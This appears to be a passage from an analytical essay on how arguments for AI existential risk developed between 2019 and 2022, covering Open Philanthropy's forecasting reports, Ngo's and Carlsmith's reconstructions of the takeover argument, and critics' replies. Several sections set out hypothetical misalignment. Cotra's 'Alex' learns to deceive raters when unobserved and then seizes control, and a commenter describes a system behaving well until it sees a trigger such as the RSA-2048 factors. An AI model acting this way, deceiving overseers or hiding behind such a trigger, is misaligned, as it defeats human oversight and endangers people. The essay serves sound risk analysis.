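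Urging a biologist to leave biosecurity for AI work requires comparing the two fields. The adviser needs reasons to think that the probability of an AI catastrophe is above the threshold for that person, not just that AI is important or neglected. The adviser should also write these reasons down so that the biologist can check them before leaving. A commenter in Garfinkel's thread suggested that the movement might keep an official, up-to-date account of the best arguments for and against its main views, which would have met much of this need.

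By this standard, general advice to leave good work on other existential risks to work on AI was not well supported in 2019. The longest arguments had serious gaps, and the newer ones did little to show how large the risk was. Some biologists may still have been right to switch, because they would have been nearly as productive in AI safety or had seen better arguments in private. It is also unclear how often anyone gave this general advice.

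## Open Philanthropy's reports on AI timelines, computing power and growth

Since 2016, Open Philanthropy had been making grants based on beliefs about AI that it had only partly explained. In 2019 it started a programme called "worldview investigations" to examine such beliefs at length. Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* that staff would identify debatable views that strongly influenced which causes got money, study the arguments on both sides, and publish their findings for outsiders to criticise. He wrote that it would be a major benefit if the work changed the organisation's views, or those of people who disagreed with it.

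His example was the view that there is a nontrivial chance of transformative AI by 2036. In 2016 he had put that chance at 10% or more.

The work went slowly. A year later, Karnofsky explained in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* that the questions drew on several fields without belonging to any, so his analysts had to learn literatures in which they would never be truly expert. The team had begun with several questions about AI risk but dropped all except whether there was a strong case that transformative AI was reasonably likely within the next couple of decades. Garfinkel, Ngo and Adamczewski had mostly criticized the arguments that AI would be dangerous, while the funder's analysts were now working on when transformative AI would arrive.

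### The computing power of a brain

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how fast a computer would have to be to do any mental task a brain can do, given the right software. He measured speed in FLOP/s, the number of basic arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, a computer performs each second.

Carlsmith gave most weight to an estimate built up from the brain's parts. A brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections through which neurons signal, and by his figures each receives a signal every one to ten seconds. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. A very simple model of a synapse needs about one operation per signal. He allowed up to 100 in case that model leaves something out, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

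He checked the range in other ways. One was to take a program that recognizes images about as well as people do, guess what fraction of the brain does the same job, and scale up. In a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he calls two of the inputs "very made-up". Another check used the minimum energy that physics requires to erase information, which would limit an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts to about 7 × 10^21 ordinary operations a second. He didn't treat this as a strict ceiling, because the brain might not work by anything like ordinary operations. He also mentioned estimates based on how quickly the brain moves information, but he hadn't vetted them.

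Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10^21. In 2020 a chip costing about $10,000 could do 10^14 FLOP/s, so if he was right, the raw speed was already affordable.

The main objection is that the simple models may leave out something important. If a computer has to update every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a signal arrives, the starting estimate rises to 10^17 or 10^18, and one detailed model of a single neuron suggests about 10^21 for the whole brain. Carlsmith discussed these possibilities himself, and stressed that running a system takes far less computation than training it. One image-recognition program uses about 10^10 operations to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many.

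Carlsmith's report had more outside checking than most earlier writing on AI risk. His background is in philosophy, and he consulted more than 30 experts and, with their approval, published notes from conversations. Several neuroscientists read drafts. Carlsmith warned that the people who agreed to talk to him may have leaned toward low estimates.

The report also made some private reasoning public. It began with arguments suggested by Dario Amodei, then one of the funder's technical advisers. It provided one input to the argument from computing power that Garfinkel had encountered only in conversation. Carlsmith thanked Garfinkel for discussing the work.

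### Cotra's forecast from biological comparisons

Ajeya Cotra, another Open Philanthropy analyst, used Carlsmith's work to estimate when someone could *train* a transformative system. Her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) starts from several biological comparisons, or "anchors", each of which suggests how much computation training might need. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra spread 90% of her confidence across the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low. In her model, the computation required falls over the years as methods improve, and transformative AI becomes feasible once developers can afford that much.

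"Transformative" AI here means AI that makes the world economy grow by about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times its present rate. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives Cotra's estimates of the chance of such AI as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Cotra posted the draft on LessWrong in September 2020 after an internal review. She asked for comments, warned that the draft might contain errors and that many of its numbers were still changing, and said that its conclusions weren't yet Open Philanthropy's official view. Her model was a computer program that readers could run with their own assumptions. An external review by Jennifer Lin appeared on the EA Forum more than two years later, in November 2022.

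One LessWrong reader called the draft the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines and compared it to a climate model. Someone who thinks data will run short before computing power can enter that assumption and see what follows. This was high praise, given Garfinkel's own comparison with climate change. Karnofsky was more careful in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He wrote that Cotra's method was the best available, but that many experts had worked on climate models for decades, whereas hers had hardly any history.

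The most basic objection is to the biological anchors. Carlsmith compared his own project to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find out whether you have enough for a new one. If you have as many as the old bridge, you have enough, but you may need far fewer. Having enough computing power also doesn't give you a design for the machine, and biology is little guide to how long people will take to find one. Yudkowsky, one of Cotra's best-known critics, rejected the whole approach in a long essay. He expected AI to arrive earlier than she did and thought the problem was more urgent.

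Cotra later moved toward the earlier dates. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives her original estimates as about a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050. By August 2022 her median was about 2040. Because two years of evidence moved her forecast by ten years, readers shouldn't rely heavily on the exact date.

### A forecast from 64 years of failure

Tom Davidson, who joined the team in 2019, examined how much one could say about AI timelines while knowing almost nothing about the technology. His *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and for no more money. Researchers have been trying to build it since a meeting at Dartmouth in 1956. A person who knew only how hard the goal looked at the start, and that everybody had failed so far,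 could still estimate the probability of success.

In the simplest version, each year of research has the same chance of success, *p*, but nobody knows what *p* is. Suppose the chance of success in the first year is 1 in 300. A convenient way to express this is to spread belief over the possible values of *p* with the density

299(1 − *p*)^298,

which favours small values and has an average of 1/300. This is the prior, meaning what someone believes before seeing any results. For a given *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Averaging that over the prior gives 299/(299 + *n*).

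1. The chance of failing in all 64 years from 1956 to 2019 is 299/363.
2. The chance of failing in all 80 years from 1956 to 2035 is 299/379.
3. Dividing the second by the first gives 363/379, the chance that the last 16 years all fail, given that the first 64 did.
4. The chance of success by 2036 is therefore 1 − 363/379 = 16/379, or about 4%.

The 64 failures change the answer only slightly. If *p* were known to be 1/300, the answer would be about 5%. The failures have little effect because the prior is already equivalent to starting with every value of *p* equally likely and then observing 298 years of failure. The starting date hardly matters either, since counting only from 2000 gives 4.8%.

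The chance assigned to the first year matters much more. If it is 1 in *m*, the chance of success in the 16 years is 16/(*m* + 79).

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance of AGI from 2020 to 2035 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 20% |
| 1 in 81 | 10% |
| 1 in 300 | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% |

Reaching Karnofsky's 10% by this route requires assuming that the field's founders had about a 1 in 80 chance of succeeding in their first year. That isn't absurd, but you can only estimate the chance from how often people achieve other ambitious research goals, and two sensible people's estimates could easily differ by a factor of three.

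The obvious weakness of the simplest version is that it treats every year alike, although far more people and computers were working on AI in 2019 than in 1956. Adding six more years without AGI puts the chance of AGI in the ten years from 2026 to 2035 at 10/379, or 2.6%. AI improved enormously during those six years, but the formula uses only the fact that nobody had built AGI. It is more useful as a check on forecasts that differ greatly from it than as a forecast to act on. Its merit is that any reader can redo the calculation in a minute, which is rare in this subject.

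### Twelve thousand years of growth

Cotra's definition of transformative AI requires the economy to grow far faster than it ever has. Two of the reports help assess whether that is possible.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) studied estimates of the world's total output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Over most of that period, growth sped up as the economy got larger. If this pattern continued, the economy would double infinitely many times in a finite period. For example, if one doubling took 20 years, the next 10, the next 5, and so on, all the doublings together would take 40 years.

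Roodman fitted a model in which growth tends to rise with the size of the economy and random shocks represent events such as plagues and wars. He ran it forward 10,000 times from 2019. In the median run, output became infinite in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

Roodman took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than recent history suggests, and could either boom or collapse. He didn't predict that output would become infinite, which is impossible. His technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), notes that the infinities disappear once the model includes natural resources, and that an explosion can then lead to an implosion. He also recalled a warning from 1960, when the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a similar curve to population and got an infinite number of people on Friday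 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked in 1968, and by 2020 it had fallen by half.

Roodman published the paper as a draft and invited comments, but the most informative check was his own. For each date, he fitted the model only to earlier data and looked at how surprising the next figure was. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than the model predicted, and the last four figures, all since 1990, were lower. So the model does worst on the industrial revolution and the period since 1990, which are probably the two periods that matter most for a forecast about a new technology. In a new version of the paper under the same title, Roodman (2026) contrasts the model with the usual expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, and his median year is still 2047.

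Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, took up the same question with more economic theory. He asked how likely it is that world output will grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. At that rate, output would double in under three years, while the last doubling took 19 years by Roodman's figures.

The natural objection is that income per person in the richest countries has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years, through the arrival of electricity and computers. Davidson's answer depends on population. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a post about his early work on the report, summarizes the argument. New ideas get harder to find, so steady growth requires ever more people looking for them. For most of history, more output also led to more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. That loop makes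 growth accelerate. It broke when richer families began having fewer children, and growth has been steady since. AI systems that could do the work of researchers might restore the loop, because a richer world could build more of them.

This explains both the long acceleration and the recent steadiness, which Roodman's model can't do. But the conclusion then holds only if AI replaces people in nearly all the work that produces growth, and nothing else, such as energy or the pace of experiments, limits growth. Open Philanthropy published reviews of the report alongside it, and Davidson devoted the report's first appendix to objections.

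### Which steps the reports tested

Set against the classic argument, the five reports bunch at one end.

| Step in the argument | What the reports add |
|---|---|
| AI will exceed human ability | Carlsmith, Cotra and Davidson on how soon this could happen |
| One system may pull far ahead suddenly | Very little, since Roodman and Davidson modelled the growth of the whole economy |
| A capable system could have almost any goal | Nothing |
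| Most goals give reasons to gain power | Nothing |
| Good behaviour in tests may be misleading | Nothing |
| Catastrophe is likely by default | Nothing |

Garfinkel's objections concern the sudden jump and the steps below it. He already expected AI to become very powerful, so a better estimate of the date wouldn't have addressed his objections. In *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, Karnofsky acknowledged that there was more to do and said the team was now studying what sorts of risks transformative AI might pose. Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI came out of that work.

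The untested steps could easily matter more. If Cotra's figure of 80% by 2100 is right and such AI, once it exists, has a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the total risk is 0.8%. If the chance is 20%, the total is 16%. The invented biologist whose threshold was 6% should stay in biosecurity in the first case and move to AI in the second. Replacing Cotra's 80% with certainty would raise either total by only a quarter. Dates matter more to someone deciding what to fund this decade, but that person also needs to know whether the AI would be dangerous.

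The five reports are also not separate pieces of support, because four colleagues wrote them for one employer. Cotra drew on Carlsmith's work, Davidson borrowed from Cotra and spent months on Roodman's model, and Carlsmith thanked all three for comments. This probably made each report better, but all five could share an assumption that was common in that office.

### Whether any grant changed

Open Philanthropy had awarded as much as $127 million in grants by the end of 2019, before any of the five reports appeared. The earliest, Roodman's post, came out in June 2020. On an unfriendly reading, the funder paid its own staff to write up a belief it already held.

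But much more money was still undecided. In 2018 Open Philanthropy had chosen to hold funds in reserve until it was more confident about its priorities. It thought more than half of its capital was reasonably likely to go eventually to improving the long-term future, and in his plans for 2020 Karnofsky called the investigations "crucial" to dividing money between that work and causes with nearer-term benefits. On this reading the reports were a real test of the case for AI work, because billions of dollars could have gone elsewhere if the analysts had found that transformative AI was very unlikely within a century.

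The annual reviews show little of what effect the test had. In the review of 2020, Karnofsky says that a model of how fast to spend on near-term causes informed a decision to give $100 million to GiveWell's top charities, but he names no decision that the AI reports informed. Karnofsky and Berger, in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, list Davidson's report on growth among the year's publications but don't connect it to a grant. Berger (2023), in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, says that spending on longtermist fields had gone up because organizations in them could now use more money. Open Philanthropy was only then revisiting how to split its budget, partly because its assets had lost almost half their value.

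The nearest thing to a link between the reports and Open Philanthropy's grants is in its call for proposals for alignment research. Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal, who wrote the section explaining the reasons for the call, cite Cotra and both of Davidson's reports for the view that AI may plausibly do most productive work later this century. The reports therefore helped explain a grant programme to applicants, but this doesn't show that the programme would have been smaller without them. The yearly totals don't show that either, since AI grants rose in 2021 only to about their 2019 level.

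Cotra's estimate of 15% by 2036 was a little above the 10% that Karnofsky had started with, so it gave Open Philanthropy no reason to cut its grants. It would be unfair to conclude from the continued funding that the reports were only for show. An unfavourable result would have been far more revealing. Davidson's simplest calculation came closest to one, at 4%, but the annual plans for 2019, 2020 and 2021 never gave a probability below which the AI budget would shrink, so even that figure had no agreed consequence. Setting a threshold in advance would have taken almost no effort and made it much easier to tell whether the reports were a test of the case for funding or a justification for it.

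In 2023 Open Philanthropy launched an essay contest that invited outsiders to try to change its mind about when AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. It offered prizes of up to $50,000 for the essays that best informed a panel of judges on those questions.

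## Written reconstructions of the takeover argument, 2020 to 2022

Open Philanthropy's first reports mostly concerned when powerful AI might arrive. Over the same years, a few researchers tried to write out why it might be dangerous. They concentrated on the takeover argument, which says that misaligned AI systems may seek and gain power over humanity. Garfinkel had objected that the classic version assumed a sudden jump in ability, assumed that developers choose a system's goals separately from its abilities, and predicted which systems developers will build by counting the ones they could build. Any new version had to defend these three steps or do without them.

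### Ngo's "second species"

In 2019 Richard Ngo counted six arguments for working on AI safety and called for better explanations from the field. His *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) then devoted about 15,000 words to one of those arguments. He had meant only to summarize existing writing, but he was dissatisfied with it. When he introduced the paper on the EA Forum, he explained that early work was less relevant to modern machine learning and that more recent work was "scattered and brief", a complaint close to Garfinkel's.

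Ngo's worry was that humans control the world because of their intelligence, and might become only its second most powerful "species" if they built something more intelligent. He set this out in four steps:

1. People will build AI systems that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those systems will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with what people want.
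4. The systems will gain control of humanity's future.

He claimed a "significant chance" that all this happens unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it. He didn't put numbers on the steps, but in the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles* he ranked them by how confident he was in each, assuming the earlier ones hold. He was most confident in the first, then the fourth, the third and the second.

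Ngo's main doubt was whether very intelligent systems would want anything on a large scale. Bostrom had argued that staying in existence and acquiring resources help with almost any goal. Ngo replied that they help only an agent whose goals are large enough to need them. He also thought human history was a poor guide, because evolution gave people a direct desire for power. We can't easily tell how much of our ambition comes from working out that power would be useful.

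In the chapter on goals and agency, *AGI safety from first principles* replaces the vague idea of an "agent" with six abilities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

- It understands that it is part of the world and affects it.
- It considers many possible plans, including long ones.
- It chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes.
- It takes account of effects that are far away or far in the future.
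- It works as a whole toward the plan it has chosen.
- It changes the plan when circumstances change.

A calculator probably has none of Ngo's six abilities. A GPS navigator has a little of the third, since it sends drivers around heavy traffic. Ngo could imagine a language model that answers questions no human can and still has none of the six. He thought a system develops such abilities only if training favours them, not simply by getting more intelligent.

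He also gave reasons to expect that it would. An agent in a complex simulated world does better if it plans ahead, especially when it has rivals. Companies will want systems that can work out how to do a broad job. And a goal learned on small tasks may grow in scope, much as some people care about the next thousand years even though evolution never selected for this.

A reader asked why Ngo hadn't discussed the familiar examples in which a machine with a modest goal seizes the world's resources to achieve it more reliably. He answered that they skip the most important part, what it means to give an AI a goal. Suppose developers reward a system each time it solves a maths problem, and it never has a chance to seize resources during training. It might learn to solve maths problems by any means possible, or only by thinking, and would earn the same rewards either way. Someone who wants a coffee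 could order ten to be surer of getting one, but hardly anybody thinks about coffee that way. This is a good reply to Bostrom's story about the system that never stops counting its 32 paperclips.

Another reader pointed out that Ngo had identified the same missing step as Garfinkel, a reason to think that people would build agents with large-scale goals. Ngo liked the comparison but didn't think Garfinkel had inspired him. He had been looking for a better definition of agency.

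The response suggests that people had wanted something like this. One LessWrong reader said it was the explanation of AI risk they would have written given a huge amount of time, and that they had often been unsure what to link to. Ngo thought such work was still scarce. He considered analysing the field's core ideas more valuable and more neglected than technical safety research, and had left full-time technical work for a PhD to do it.

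Ngo also warned against avoiding this work by arguing, as some people do, that AI safety should be a major priority even if the chance of catastrophe is much less than 1%. He replied that if the chance is that low, the field's concepts and arguments are probably confused, and researchers need to sort them out before they can start making AI safer. Garfinkel had thought that even a chance of 1% or less justified a lot of work.

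### What Garfinkel and others said about the draft

Ngo had circulated the report as a Google document. Unlike most people who did this, he then published most of the substantive comments, in *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*. They include at least one case of a critic changing someone's mind.

That exchange was about utility functions, which score every outcome by how much an agent wants it. Ngo had written that practically any behaviour maximizes some utility function, so saying that an advanced AI will have one tells us little. Buck Shlegeris disagreed. He expected an argument by Steve Omohundro, an early writer on AI risk, to show that such a system would try to gain resources and protect itself. Garfinkel answered that the argument can't rule out other behaviour. He said it shows at most that a large portion of possible utility functions would lead an agent to accumulate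 resources, just as a large portion of possible car designs have no working steering wheel. Shlegeris replied that he had changed his mind.

Another commenter, Matthew Graves, then offered a better argument for expecting AI systems to seek power. The laws of aerodynamics don't limit which planes people can build, only which ones stay in the air. Similarly, a system that gathers resources may work better, so developers who want a working system will tend to end up with one that does this. Graves's argument concerns what developers select, which Garfinkel had said the classic argument left out.

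Ngo thought the pressure toward agency depended on how a system was trained. If developers train systems to compete in a simulated world, he considered that pressure almost certain. If they teach a system language, then mathematics, then other ways of handling information, he thought the pressure could be very weak. He thought either outcome was possible for a single system rewarded for building interesting things in a world of its own.

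Garfinkel also questioned whether developers would be as reckless as Ngo feared. Ngo had written that there would be strong economic reasons to ignore a lack of safety guarantees. Garfinkel pointed to self-driving cars, where a single death in an Uber test seemed to slow the whole industry, although ordinary crashes in the United States kill about 30,000 people a year. He added that the US Air Force had been slow to adopt drones despite their obvious usefulness. These examples support his general optimism about warnings, but a system that is hiding its goals may not produce a failure as easy to recognize as a crash.

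Ngo had argued that developers can't reproduce in training the situations in which a treacherous turn would happen. Graves, one of the commenters, thought they often could. For example, they could give a simulated robot access to a simulated button that delivers its reward, see whether it steals the button, and correct it if it does. He made an exception for signals that developers can't fake, such as the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes whose factors nobody has published. A system could behave well until it saw the right factors. It could infer from them that it was no longer in a simulation its developers were able to build.

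Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI forecasting, disputed Ngo's claim that it is very hard to take over the world. He replied that Cortés and Pizarro had conquered large empires with tiny forces, and attributed their success mostly to technology, experience and organization. He proposed a test using the board game Diplomacy, with one champion playing six amateurs. If skill made no difference, the champion would win one game in seven, so an 80% win rate would suggest that a large advantage in skill makes takeover easy. Ngo thought the test would reveal a lot about Diplomacy but very little about the world, because small changes to the rules could raise or lower the champion's win rate.

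Will MacAskill made the comment that bears most on effective altruism's priorities. He distinguished two claims. The first is that AI systems will at some point determine most of what happens, and the result probably won't be what we want. The second adds that this will happen fast and within our lifetimes, and that we can change how it goes with very long-lasting effects. (The classic version also adds that a single system will become more powerful than all the others combined.) MacAskill found the first claim fairly uncontroversial and every addition highly controversial. He said that for longtermists choosing between causes, most of the disagreement was about the additions.

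Ngo agreed that he was mainly defending the first claim and that he should probably say more about whether people could make a lasting difference. MacAskill thought this would be much harder to show if many generations of AI systems gradually took over the economy. Ngo was willing to defer to Open Philanthropy on timing, and was still largely doing so in March 2022, when he told the podcast host Daniel Filan that Cotra's report was a solid baseline (Filan, in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*). Ngo's report is therefore not a separate reason to think that AI will arrive soon.

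### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he made public in April 2021, covers more of MacAskill's second claim. Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, as part of the same programme as his report on the brain. He limited the argument to the period up to 2070, partly to remind himself and his readers that they might live to see it proved right or wrong. He also gave each premise a probability, which neither Bostrom nor Ngo had done.

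The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which must have three properties. They have *advanced* abilities that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. They make and carry out *plans* to achieve objectives. They are also *strategically* aware, meaning that they understand what would follow from gaining or losing power over people. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, doesn't qualify because its plans cover only the board. A language model that merely writes a good business plan doesn't qualify either, because it isn't using the plan to achieve an objective.

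Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so the chance of the whole sequence is the product.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
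| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the answer to about 5% and called it "highly-unstable". In May 2022 he added in a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

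This layout is useful mainly because it lets critics say exactly where they disagree. Garfinkel expected people to see the danger from early failures, while the systems were still weak. He could accept Carlsmith's first four premises and give the fifth a low probability. Carlsmith thought there was a 60% chance that people would prevent permanent disempowerment even after AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage.

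The third premise deals with Garfinkel's aeroplane objection by comparing designs that developers might choose. It depends on whether systems that seem good enough to deploy are much easier to make than safe systems. Carlsmith also did not rely on utility functions or assume that a system's objectives would be simple or long-term.

For the second premise, Carlsmith listed reasons why developers might not need APS systems at all. For instance, translating a text or classifying a protein doesn't seem to require strategic planning, and specialized systems may need less of it. He drew heavily on an unpublished document by Garfinkel, making this private criticism public and crediting Garfinkel for it. Carlsmith still expected planning and strategic awareness to be useful for many jobs, and thought systems with these abilities might be the easiest to build.

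Carlsmith disagreed with Garfinkel, Adamczewski and Ngo about how far the arguments had drifted. The main idea had stayed roughly constant for him and others he knew: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and might have reasons to disempower people if their objectives were wrong. He didn't think this idea required a sudden jump. This may accurately describe what he and his acquaintances had believed all along, but he was writing in 2021, and newcomers who had read only *Superintelligence* could not have known that the jump was optional.

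He also acknowledged weak points. He called the comparison with humans and chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight", since chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of how they build AI. He also said the vagueness of ideas like "agentic planning" was one of the most likely reasons that arguments of this kind could mislead.

### How far the answer moves

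Since the probabilities are multiplied together, halving any one of them halves the total. The effect of raising one depends on how far it is from 100%. The sixth premise is already at 95%, so certainty about it would add almost nothing to the total, but the probabilities of the third and fifth could each more than double.

| Change to Carlsmith's original figures | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
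| APS systems are certain to be feasible by 2070 | 7.9% |
| Third premise rises from 40% to 80% | 10.3% |
| Third premise falls from 40% to 10% | 1.3% |
| Fifth premise rises from 40% to 90% | 11.6% |
| Every premise rises by ten points (the sixth to 100%) | 12.7% |
| Every premise falls by ten points | 1.6% |

The last two rows matter most for anyone using the number. Few people could explain why they gave a premise 40% and not 50%, but ten points either way on each premise moves the total from under 2% to nearly 13%. The invented biologist whose threshold was 6% should stay in biosecurity on Carlsmith's first estimate and move to AI on his second. (The threshold was for the whole century, and Carlsmith's figure stops at 2070 and covers only this kind of catastrophe, so the comparison is rough.)

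Carlsmith's note about the increase gives only the new total. Doubling the probability of the third premise would produce that total, and so would slightly raising the probability of every premise. The practical consequences depend on which premises changed. If alignment had come to look harder, that would be a reason to fund technical research, while less faith in people's ability to respond might favour work on governance. Carlsmith didn't want readers to focus on the number, though, and hoped that laying out the argument would make it easier to debate.

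### The reviews and the trouble with multiplying

Open Philanthropy asked for reviews of the report and published them. The reviewers included Garfinkel, Kokotajlo, Nate Soares of MIRI, and several academic philosophers, among them Christian Tarsney and David Thorstad. Their estimates of the risk ranged from far below 0.001% (Thorstad) to more than 75% (Soares). The figures are too far apart to average, but they show that people could read the same 50 or so pages, understand the steps, and still disagree about almost everything that matters for a decision.

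Soares objected to the method as well as the numbers. He suspected that splitting a conclusion into many stages and multiplying their probabilities biases the answer downward. The arithmetic is correct if each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, but people may instead judge each stage afresh. If AI systems have already sought power and done a trillion dollars of damage, then alignment has turned out to be hard and developers careless, and both facts should raise the estimate for the next stage.

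People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities. Suppose someone would put the chance of catastrophe at about 74% if asked directly. To reach that figure by multiplying the probabilities of six premises, they would need to give each one about 95%. If caution leads them to give each one 80% instead, the result drops to 26%.

Carlsmith warned about multi-step arguments when he gave his probabilities, and he included an appendix meant to prevent some of the problems they cause. One good check is to merge some stages and see whether the answer still looks right. His third, fourth and fifth premises together imply about a 10% chance that AI systems permanently disempower humanity, given that people can build APS systems and have strong incentives to do so. Someone who accepts the three separate figures but thinks 10% is absurdly low has made a mistake somewhere, though the check doesn't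 show where.

The same bias can also make disaster look too likely. An optimist's story has stages too, such as developers noticing the problem, finding a solution and agreeing to use it. If there are six such stages and each is given 80%, the chance that everything goes well is only 26%. So Soares's objection is a good reason to distrust the exact total, but it doesn't establish that the right figure is much higher. To show that, he needed his own reasons for thinking that alignment is very hard.

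Later writers reused Carlsmith's structure. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) includes a table that matches his premises to its own claims. The match is loose for his third premise, which is that safe systems will be *much harder* to build. The review claims only that *some* capable systems will develop misaligned goals. Evidence for that claim is much easier to find, and it doesn't by itself support Carlsmith's premise. Carlsmith also condensed his argument into *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, a chapter in a 2025 Oxford University Press collection on longtermism.

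### Two accounts of how training could go wrong

Carlsmith's third premise depends on how developers train AI, and two texts from 2022 examined that training more closely. In July Ajeya Cotra published *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She imagined a company training one large neural network, which she called Alex, to do all kinds of work on a computer. People rate what Alex does, and training strengthens whatever behavior earns high ratings. She assumed the company is racing its competitors and takes only fairly obvious safety measures.

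1. To do difficult research well, Alex has to understand a great deal about the world, including how people train and rate it.
2. Raters make mistakes. Sometimes Alex will get a higher rating by hiding a failure or telling people what they want to hear than by being honest.
3. Training therefore rewards doing whatever gets a good rating, which usually looks like being helpful.
4. If the raters catch Alex deceiving them and mark it down, it may learn to be honest, or it may learn to deceive them only when they won't notice.
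5. Once many copies of Alex are doing research faster than people can follow, behaving well may no longer be the best way to get what it wants. Taking control may be better.

Cotra's argument addresses Garfinkel's second objection better than anything in the classic argument. She agreed with him that training produces goals and abilities together. But he had expected developers to notice a cleaning robot's mistakes, while she focused on faults that nobody notices, and a more capable system could have more of these.

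Cotra's weakest step is the last, which requires Alex to care about something beyond its present task enough to take over the world for it. Ngo's maths example shows why that doesn't follow automatically, since the same ratings could produce a system that tries to please its raters only within its assigned job. Cotra's conclusion also assumes that companies take no specific countermeasures, as her title makes clear, so a reader still needs to estimate how likely they are to take some and how well those would work.

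Ngo returned to the subject in August with *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (Ngo, 2022), a report he meant to be succinct and technically grounded. In the EA Forum version, he explained that earlier presentations, including Carlsmith's and his own, had mostly consisted of abstract principles. He now wanted to tie the argument to how people train neural networks. Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann co-wrote a later version with him.

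Ngo, Chan and Mindermann described how a system might learn to exploit mistakes in its rewards while understanding that people are watching, pick up goals that carry over to situations unlike its training, and then seek power to achieve them. Cotra had told one detailed story about one company, whereas they separated the story into hypotheses that machine learning researchers could test one at a time, and cited experiments relevant to each. This made the argument easier to check, though in 2022 most of the experiments involved systems far too weak to take power.

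### The three gaps after the rewriting

None of these writers assumed that one system would suddenly leap ahead of all the others, but their arguments still required AI to advance faster than people could respond. Ngo thought his argument would hold for a transition lasting anywhere from a month to a decade. He told Filan that he expected a noticeable ramp-up, but that it might be over before governments had reacted. The coronavirus took months or years to change people's thinking, and climate change has taken decades. Framing speed this way turns a claim about technology into one about institutions, which is easier to study, and takes up Shah's earlier doubt about whether people would make good use of a warning.

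| Text | Sudden jump | Goals separate from abilities | Counting possible designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo, 2020 | Avoids it, though AI must still move faster than people respond | Mostly closes the gap by tracing both to training | Replaces the count with reasons to expect large-scale goals, which he trusts least |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Avoids it, and gives 40% to people failing to regain control | Gives 40% to safe systems being much harder to build | Compares designs that developers would find attractive |
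| Cotra, 2022 | Avoids it, but assumes research that people can't keep up with | Closes the gap for one method of training | Closes it only if a system trained on ratings wants more than its present task |
| Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022 | Avoids it | Closes the gap with testable hypotheses about training | Gives reasons why training might favour power-seeking, without a probability |

"Closes" means only that the writer supplied the missing step, which may still be wrong. But a critic in 2022 could dispute Cotra's account of ratings or Carlsmith's 40% estimate. Earlier, Garfinkel often had to reconstruct the argument before he could object to it.

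By the end of 2022, the newer arguments no longer existed only in short posts. That had been a fair complaint about 2019, and Ngo and Carlsmith both cite Garfinkel in ways that suggest he helped make it out of date. But the advice Garfinkel objected to most also needed a comparison between causes, and Carlsmith stated at the outset that he was not addressing what anyone could do to lower the risk, or how that work compared with work on other problems.

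## Whether the written case has had independent critics

Garfinkel had also complained that few people were looking for mistakes, and reports like Ngo's and Carlsmith's don't change that unless somebody outside the writer's circle reads them. Colleagues may miss what the writer missed, or may have reasons not to look very hard. An independent critic, as the term is used here, passes three tests:

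- Competence: the critic knows enough about AI, forecasting or the analysis of arguments to recognize a mistake.
- Close reading: the critic is willing to work through the best version of the argument.
- No stake: the critic's income, reputation and friendships don't depend on the answer.

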